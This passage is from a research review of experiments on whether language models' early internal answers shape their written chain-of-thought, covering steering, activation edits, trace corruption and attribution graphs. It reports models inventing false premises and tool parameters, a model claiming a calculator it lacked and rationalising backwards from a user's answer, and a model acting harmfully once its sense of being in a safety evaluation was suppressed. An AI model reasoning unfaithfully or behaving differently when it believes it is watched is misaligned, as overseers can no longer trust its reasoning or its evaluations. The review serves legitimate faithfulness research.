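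The two classifications agreed on 81.5% of traces. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against a general breakdown, because the model has to produce false premises that fit the new answer. This argument is convincing for the confabulated traces, but more than half of the sample had both faults. Hallucination became more common as the steering got stronger, so flips from weak steering are better evidence. The whistleblowing example came from the weakest setting, α = 2.

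### Whether steering changed the early answer

The steering continued until the end of the response, so it also acted on the answer tokens. It could have pushed the model towards a different option at that point without changing the early answer. The model would then write correct premises followed by a conclusion that does not follow from them, which is the pattern called non-entailment.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase would help separate the two explanations, but they leave that to future work. They argue that the uncertainty is about where the steering acts, not what the direction represents. They computed the direction only from activations before the reasoning, and steering along it changed the content of the reasoning as well as the answer.

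They also passed the direction through each model's output layer, as in the logit lens. The top words included "impossible" for Anachronisms and "unacceptable" for Social Chemistry, along with many unrelated fragments. They conclude that the direction is meaningful, affects the answer and is available before the reasoning starts, but they take no position on whether steering changes an early commitment to an answer.

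The random order of the options supports part of this reply. "No" was sometimes option A and sometimes option B, so the steering could not work just by making one letter more likely. But a direction that represents "implausible" could still make the model more likely to choose whichever option has that meaning when it answers. It could also make each sentence more sceptical as the model writes it, which would produce false premises without changing anything that came before the reasoning.

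The experiment is therefore good evidence that the direction can influence a response while the model is writing it. It is weaker evidence that the early answer itself influenced the response, because the researchers also changed the model's internal state after the reasoning had begun.

Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and even on that task, steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on the text they write and less on an early answer.

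The steering method might also have been unsuitable for GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. Esakkiraja and colleagues excluded this model from their steering experiments because they thought its design required a different technique.

### Steering a decision to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They computed the average activation before the reasoning for requests that led to a tool call, and subtracted the average for requests that did not. Then they added or subtracted this vector on 100 new requests for each model, benchmark and direction. These are the percentages of decisions that flipped at the highest strength:

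| Model and benchmark | From call to no call | From no call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, but the lowest figure at this strength is 11%. The highest strength was α = 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where it was 30 because the activations were much larger. As in Cox and colleagues' experiment, these pushes were many times larger than the gap between the two averages.

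As a stricter control than a random direction, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction that separated true from false statements in a logic task, with activations of similar size. This flipped no decisions in either model, so a large push along a meaningful direction is not enough to change them. The result also suggests that few of the flips came from ordinary variation between runs.

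Steering had more effect on Qwen3-4B when the model reasoned. On When2Call, it induced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. The model may have built on the steered sentences as it wrote and amplified a small early change. But the researchers added the vector during both prompt processing and generation, so reasoning also gave them more tokens to steer. As in the experiment by Cox and colleagues, the steering could have acted directly on the final decision.

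Steering made most traces longer. When it induced a tool call in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the average trace grew from 420 to 735 tokens. When the model still called a tool despite being steered against it, its reasoning grew from 208 to 477 tokens.

Before steering, the decisions that later flipped had longer reasoning traces on average than those that did not, for both models, both benchmarks and both steering directions. If models reason for longer when a decision is difficult, steering mainly changed decisions that were already less settled. A high flip rate would then be weak evidence about requests on which the model had a firm early answer.

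### How the models justified the new decision

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play the song, but when steered, it argued that the user might want to use the volume tool, then set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each steered response with the original and assign the change to one of six categories. The two models chose the same category for 62% to 93% of responses, depending on the setting, compared with about 17% expected from random choices. However, both models were told which response was steered and in which direction, and this may have influenced their choices.

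When steering induced a tool call, the model often invented support for it. On When2Call, the judges agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced calls, and in 53 of these they found that the model had made up facts, parameter values or something the user wanted. They agreed on 27 cases where steering prevented a call. The main change was longer hesitation in 18 of these, and the model argued smoothly for its new decision in only 7.

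Some of this difference may come from the actions themselves. A model that calls a tool has to invent any required parameter values the user has not provided, but it can decline to call the tool without inventing anything.

### A correctness direction for each option

The steering experiments above involved choices between two answers. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, instead looked for a signal attached to each option in a list. In models from three families, it found a direction that tracked how strongly the model treated an option as correct. The signal appeared at the last few tokens of the option and at the punctuation mark after it.

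Steering along this direction made the models write false reasoning to support the chosen option. The paper also reports that post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics. This is consistent with other researchers' finding that early answers were weaker on such questions.

This correctness direction marks a particular option, so steering along it has a clear target. The directions that Nwadike and colleagues tested, without finding a consistent benefit, tracked whether a solution was going well. The signal here is also on the option tokens, which all come before the reasoning, so a researcher who edited only those tokens would change the model's early preference without editing any later tokens.

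### Moving late representations to an earlier point

Transplants can also test whether a state that the model reached by reasoning is useful without that reasoning. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tried this on QwQ-32B with puzzles about stacking blocks. They disguised some of the puzzles by replacing the usual terms with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the disguised ones. When it solved a disguised puzzle, it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

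As the model reasoned about the disguised puzzles, its activations for "attack" became more similar to its activations for other words that stood for "pick up" in other versions. Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged these refined activations over 40 solved puzzles. Then they blended them into the activations for the same terms in 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of the reasoning:

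blended activation = ⅔ × old activation + ⅓ × refined activation

The researchers then rescaled the result to the length of the original activation. For example, with a made-up activation of (8, 3) and the vector (2, −2), the result is (6, 1.33) before rescaling and (8.34, 1.85) after. The rescaled activation has a different direction from the original but the same length.

From about layer 20 on, the refined activations improved accuracy more than random vectors of the same size. Averages across several disguised vocabularies worked best, which suggests that they contained information about an action's role and not only about one word. In the earliest layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meaning of words such as "attack".

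The average gain was small, but for some vocabularies and layers the gain reached 10 percentage points, for example from 33% to 43%. However, a score of 33% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the largest of many gains will be partly due to luck.

In another test, Kharlapenko and colleagues completely replaced the activations for the disguised terms with the refined version of the right action or a shuffled version that belonged to another action. Accuracy was higher with the right version. But the model still did reasonably well when one vector replaced every action, so it could recover much of the information it needed from elsewhere.

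These results support a limited claim about sufficiency. The refined activations can substitute to a small extent for the text that produced them, but the model still had to write out most of its solution. The activations also represent the meanings of actions rather than an answer, and the researchers inserted them after the model had started reasoning.

### Swapping concepts the model has not written down

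An answer may depend on intermediate steps that never appear in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the J-lens, the tool that ranked "Canberra" first in Gemma 3 4B before the model had written any reasoning. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. It finds these directions by averaging the effects of small changes to the activations over a thousand prompts.

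The researchers also use the same directions to measure how strongly an activation points towards each of two words, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if an activation for the Mbappé question has a strength of 6 for "football" and 1 for "basketball", the swap changes these to 1 for "football" and 6 for "basketball". Both amounts come from the model's own activation, so the edit avoids the very large changes used in most steering experiments.

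According to Anthropic, which developed the method, these unspoken concepts help the model perform tasks that require silent reasoning. Once "France" is active, for instance, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed all of these representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but had trouble with more complex silent reasoning.

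In other tests, researchers removed representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", which were active when the model was in a safety evaluation. The model then sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown otherwise, so a concept can affect what a model does even if the model never writes it down.

These experiments change a model's unspoken steps, which probes alone cannot do. However, they mostly examine what a model works out silently, not whether an early answer persists through a long written trace. To test that, a researcher could adapt them by swapping two possible answers inside the model at the end of the prompt and then letting it reason. This would work better for "Canberra" than for an answer that takes a whole phrase, because the J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

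### Confining the edit to the state before reasoning

To test directly whether a model's early answer affects its final answer, researchers would change only the activations that exist before the reasoning starts, then let the model write its reasoning and final answer without further interference. If the final answer changed, the early activations must have influenced it, either through the written reasoning or by a path that bypasses the text.

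The edit should also have a natural size. Instead of adding many times w, a researcher can move the activation just far enough to match a typical question with the other answer:

new activation = x + (c − x · u) × u

Here u is w scaled to a length of 1, and c is the average value of x · u for questions that led to the other answer. In the two-number example, c is 5.66 for "yes" questions, and x · u is 3.54 for the activation (8, 3). The edit turns (8, 3) into (9.5, 1.5), where x · u equals the "yes" average. The new activation is close to those the model produces on its own.

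Researchers should test the same edit twice, once when the model answers immediately and once when it reasons first. Suppose the edit changes 80 of 100 immediate answers but only 10 of 100 reasoned ones. Then it has clearly reached the early answer, but that answer seldom decides the outcome when the model reasons. If the edit changes almost none of the immediate answers, it has probably missed the early answer, and researchers can't interpret the result with reasoning. They can measure how many answers change for other reasons by making an equally large edit along an unrelated direction and by repeating runs with no edit.

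It is hard to decide how many of the prompt's tokens to edit. If the researcher changes only the last token's activations, the model can still use those of the earlier tokens, and may work out its original answer again as soon as it starts to write. Editing more tokens makes this less likely but may change the question, as may have happened when Kudo and colleagues transplanted the activations of a number from one arithmetic problem into another.

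## Experiments that change the written reasoning

Suppose a researcher edits only the activations at the end of the Mbappé prompt to favour A, and the model then reasons and answers A. The early answer affected the final answer in that run, but the result does not show whether it did so through the written reasoning, through a path that bypasses it, or both.

### Total, direct and text-carried effects

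To separate the early state's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning, the researcher runs each question twice, once normally and once with the edited early state, and saves both traces. The researcher then gives the normal trace to the model with the edited state, and the trace from the edited run to the model with the normal state. The model must answer immediately after each trace.

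Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| Early state | Trace | Answers that flip | Name of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | From the normal run | 0% | (baseline) |
| Edited | From the edited run | 60% | Total |
| Edited | From the normal run | 15% | Direct |
| Normal | From the edited run | 40% | Text-carried |

The direct and text-carried effects add up to 55%, which is less than the total effect of 60%, so on at least five questions the answer flips only when the state and the trace both change. The sum can also exceed the total if either change alone is enough to flip the answer on many questions, because those questions count towards both effects.

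Statisticians have a version of this calculation in which the parts always add up. In the formula given in *MediEncoder* (2026), the second part starts from where the first one ends:

total = (60 − 15) + (15 − 0) = 45 + 15

The 45 is the effect of changing the trace while the early state stays edited, and the 40 in the table is the effect of changing it while the state stays normal. Neither is the single correct measure of the text's influence. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total. It notes that the two effects then add up to the total by definition, so their sum cannot confirm that the measurements are right. Reporting all four flip rates avoids the problem.

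The direct effect includes every influence of the edited early state that does not depend on which words the trace contains. The name is slightly misleading because this influence can still pass through the trace. As the model reads the normal trace, it computes new activations for every token, and these can draw on the edited state.

When Kudo and colleagues transplanted activations between arithmetic problems in their preprint, the total effect was 100% and the direct effect was zero.

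Macar and colleagues measured how much a hint in the prompt affects the model's answer through the written reasoning. They chose 40 MMLU problems on which a professor's supposed opinion made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each problem, they took a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the trace's first sentence, then from its first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. Because the new prompt contains no hint, any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer must come from the transplanted sentences.

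### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrases and filler

Most experiments on written reasoning leave the early state alone. They keep the question, change the trace and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues set the pattern in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, with four tests on a model of 175 billion parameters:

- Truncation collects a forced answer after each sentence.
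- For an inserted mistake, a second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continues from there.
- For a paraphrase, another model rewords the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and the first model continues.
- Filler replaces the whole trace with dots.

The traces were short, about four sentences on average. For truncation and mistakes, Lanham and colleagues summarised the results as an area over the curve, which is roughly one minus the average share of answers that stayed the same. It is zero if the answer never changed. These are the results for five of their eight multiple-choice sets:

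| Question set | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

Reasoning hardly improved accuracy on LogiQA, yet answers depended on it more there than on any other task tested except AQuA. Reasoning can therefore change many answers without making them more accurate overall. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so its exact wording probably didn't contain hidden information that helped the model answer.

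Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how often reasoning changed their answers. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed fewer answers in the 175-billion-parameter model than in the 13-billion-parameter model. They took this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. But the larger model's higher accuracy could explain why its answers changed less often.

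In later versions of these tests, some researchers inserted sentences that the model itself had written, because sentences from elsewhere often have little effect. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning trace with a single ellipsis because they had earlier found that repeated filler gave less reliable measurements.

Traces usually state the answer near the end, so a model can copy it without using the earlier steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* proposes that corruption tests mainly detect this copying when a model reads a finished trace. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), models read partial traces written by other models and had to answer at once. Their success on AIME competition problems depended largely on whether the trace already contained the answer, while the reading model's own ability played a larger part on MMLU-Pro. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026)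 reports that supplied rationales kept most of their benefit after explicit answer statements were removed. Researchers who swap traces should still remove those statements first, because otherwise the text-carried effect they measure may be only copying.

### How an edit changes what it measures

A model can also keep its answer after an inserted mistake because it reads and corrects the mistake. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, using GPT-OSS-20B and 256 sums of two three-digit numbers. They gave every trace the same format. For 111 + 435, the trace is "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546", followed by the sum.

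Researchers changed one number in the model's written reasoning and looked at the next result it wrote. If the second 511 is changed to 611, the model should write 641 if it relies on that number and 541 if it ignores it. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average across five steps, but only 21.1% of the time for the step in this example.

When Kang and colleagues edited the result of the last addition in the reasoning trace, the model restated the original sum about half the time. They conclude that in those cases the model had determined its answer independently of the trace. That seems too strong, because "541 + 5" was still in the text and the model could have added them again.

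They also let the model continue freely after an edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 44, the model explicitly corrected the error, and in 2 it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the other 14, it reached the right answer by adding an otherwise unnecessary step or by ignoring its own arithmetic. A test that checks only the final answer would count 58 of the 60 as unaffected by the text. But a model that corrects an error has used the text, and it may also rely on the text when there is no error.

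Kang and colleagues suspected that the model shifts its attention away from an edited number. To test this, they recorded the attention weights from 20 other sums and forced the model to use them while it processed the edited traces:

| Attention weights | Followed the edited number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Copied from other edited runs | 14.7% |

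The last row is a control showing that copying attention weights does not by itself make the model follow an edit. The edited number had much more influence when the model processed it as it processes ordinary text, so the simple edit probably underestimates how much the model relies on this step in a normal run. The 73.3% is not the figure for a normal run either, because fixing the attention may also stop the model from checking its work.

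The effect of an edit also depends on whether it is consistent with the rest of the trace. The trace contains 511 twice, and changing only the first copy altered the next result in 9.4% of cases, while changing both altered it in 100%. Similarly, changing only the last mention of the sum had no effect on the final output, but changing the last two mentions altered it in 99.2% of cases. A single edit creates a contradiction that the model can detect, and a second, matching edit removes it.

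It is unclear how a model registers an edit to its reasoning. When Kang and colleagues subtracted an activation direction that other researchers had linked to backtracking, the model followed the edit in 56.6% of cases, up from 21.1%. But activations for edited and unedited reasoning hardly differed along that direction, so the model may not normally use it to register edits. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models represent their own reasoning differently from a rewording with the same meaning, so even a harmless edit may change how they process the reasoning.

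Kang and colleagues call for methods that reduce, control for or measure such side effects, but they offer no general remedy. Copying attention weights made the model follow edits less often at the step that restates the sum, regardless of which runs the weights came from, so it is not such a method.

Researchers can disable positions in the trace instead of rewriting them, which avoids introducing false statements. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) disabled positions in the prompt and in the trace separately on counting tasks, and concluded that the models read the final count from the trace. Disabled positions are also abnormal for a model, but they do not give it a wrong number to correct.

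### Comparing traces that the model wrote itself

Another approach compares reasoning traces without editing them. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They sampled five traces per request and five responses per trace, then scored each response from 0 to 1 for compliance. In all four models, scores varied less among responses that shared a trace than among all the responses to a request.

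On some requests, the standard deviation fell from about 0.5 to almost zero. The model complied after some traces and refused after others, but hardly ever did both after the same trace. A sample of five responses tends to show slightly less spread than a sample of 25 even if the trace has no effect, but that bias is far too small to explain the drop.

The prompt's activations are the same in all 25 runs, so the text of the traces must explain why one led to refusal and another to compliance. The activations may still have influenced the odds, for example by making four out of five traces lead to refusal. When all 25 responses agree, the comparison can't show whether the model decided before writing the trace or reached the same decision in every trace.

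### Which steps still affect the answer

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to find the point in a trace after which the text stops mattering. They corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it and measured the model's margin, the gap between its raw score for the correct answer and its score for the closest rival:

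loss = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. If it rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50%, which means that the model favoured the correct answer more strongly after the corruption. The table shows the average losses on GSM8K word problems and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions about invented categories:

| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA |
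|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1% | 84.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5% | −52.5% |

The paper's main text swaps the PrOntoQA figures for Llama and DeepSeek, but its tables agree on the values given here.

Gemma got 99% of the PrOntoQA questions right, and corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had computed the answer before writing its reasoning and that the reasoning was a distraction. But the corrupted reasoning was also shorter. Gemma might have become just as confident if the researchers had cut the reasoning at the same point and left the last step intact.

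Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest average loss the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the trace and report that later steps have little or negative influence. The positions they list range more widely, from step 5 of 8 on GSM8K to the last of 16 steps for two models on PrOntoQA. For those two models, no steps follow the horizon, so there is no later drop in influence to observe. They also acknowledge that a small loss at one step may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough. The model could have reached its answer by reading those steps, without having an answer before it started to write.

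### Separating content from length

Deleting steps changes both what a trace contains and how long it is. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, separated the two in image generators that use a passage of reasoning before they draw. They kept the prompt, generator and random seed fixed and replaced only the passage. The prompts described something without naming it, and a judge model scored each image from 0 to 2. These are some of the results for a generator called BAGEL:

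| Replacement passage | Average words | Change from no passage |
|---|---|---|
| Filler with no relevant content | 139 | −0.05 |
| The model's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 |
| One sentence from another model | 30 | +0.34 |
| A correct reference description | 37 | +0.64 |

Length alone did not help, and one relevant sentence did about as well as the full reasoning. Human raters found no clear difference between the reference description and the model's own reasoning on 40 of the prompts, so the reference description may not be better.

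Xu and colleagues also asked the model in advance to name what each prompt described. Inserting that name raised the score by 0.33 when it was right and by 0.05 when it was wrong. Researchers studying early answers could use the same design by recording each immediate answer before choosing any trace, then comparing the effects of traces that agree with it and traces that contradict it. The score increases do not carry over, because an image generator uses the passage as a description of what to draw.

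### Tracing a written step back to its source

Researchers can also look inside the model for what produced a written step. To build an attribution graph, they break the model's activations into features, many of which people can interpret, and estimate how these features contribute to the next token. Graphs for three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku each show a different relationship between the written reasoning and the model's internal computation.

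When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its trace included the square root of 64, and the graph contained features that performed that calculation. For the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it did not have one. The graph showed what looked like a guess, with no sign of a calculation.

In the third case, the user claimed to have solved the cosine problem, which also required multiplying the cosine by 5, and to have got 4 by hand. According to the graph, the model worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it wrote down as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the trace ended at the new suggestion each time, but similar suggestions did not change the model's result for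 the square root.

The written 0.8 was a rationalisation, but it may still have helped produce the final answer, since 0.8 times 5 is 4. The graph covers the path from the suggested answer to the written step. To test the rest of the path, researchers would have to change the 0.8 and see whether the final answer changed.

These are single examples, and the graphs leave out some of the model's computation, so the model may have done a calculation that the method missed. The 4 came from the user, so this case does not show that a model treats its own early answer the same way.

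### Why following the text does not rule out an early answer

A model can follow a supplied trace to a wrong answer even when it can solve the problem without reasoning. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, two versions of a model answered 98% and 99% of the problems correctly without reasoning. On ten problems that both versions got right this way, one version had written a trace that ended in a wrong answer. Supplying that trace led to the same wrong answer on all ten. Ten problems is a small sample, but the result agrees with the misleading-reasoning test by Cox and colleagues, which changed many answers that a probe had predicted almost perfectly.

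An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's margin for B over A on the Mbappé question is the sum of 2 points from its early state and 5 points from reasoning that supports B. Reasoning that supports A contributes −5 instead, and an edited early state contributes −2:

| Early state | Reasoning | Margin for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours B | Supports B | 7 | 99.9% |
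| Favours B | Removed | 2 | 88% |
| Favours B | Supports A | −3 | 5% |
| Favours A | Supports B | 3 | 95% |
| Favours A | Supports A | −7 | 0.1% |

In an ordinary run, the model's early state and its written reasoning both push towards B. If researchers remove the reasoning, the model usually still answers B, which makes the text look unnecessary. But the same model usually switches to A if they reverse the reasoning, so the text looks decisive.

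The fourth row tests for a direct effect. The final answer usually stays at B even though the edited early state favours A, because the supplied trace has a stronger effect. If the model wrote its own trace from that edited state, it might write reasoning that supports A, as in the last row. An early answer that affects the final answer mainly by shaping the reasoning will therefore seem to have almost no influence in any experiment that supplies the trace.
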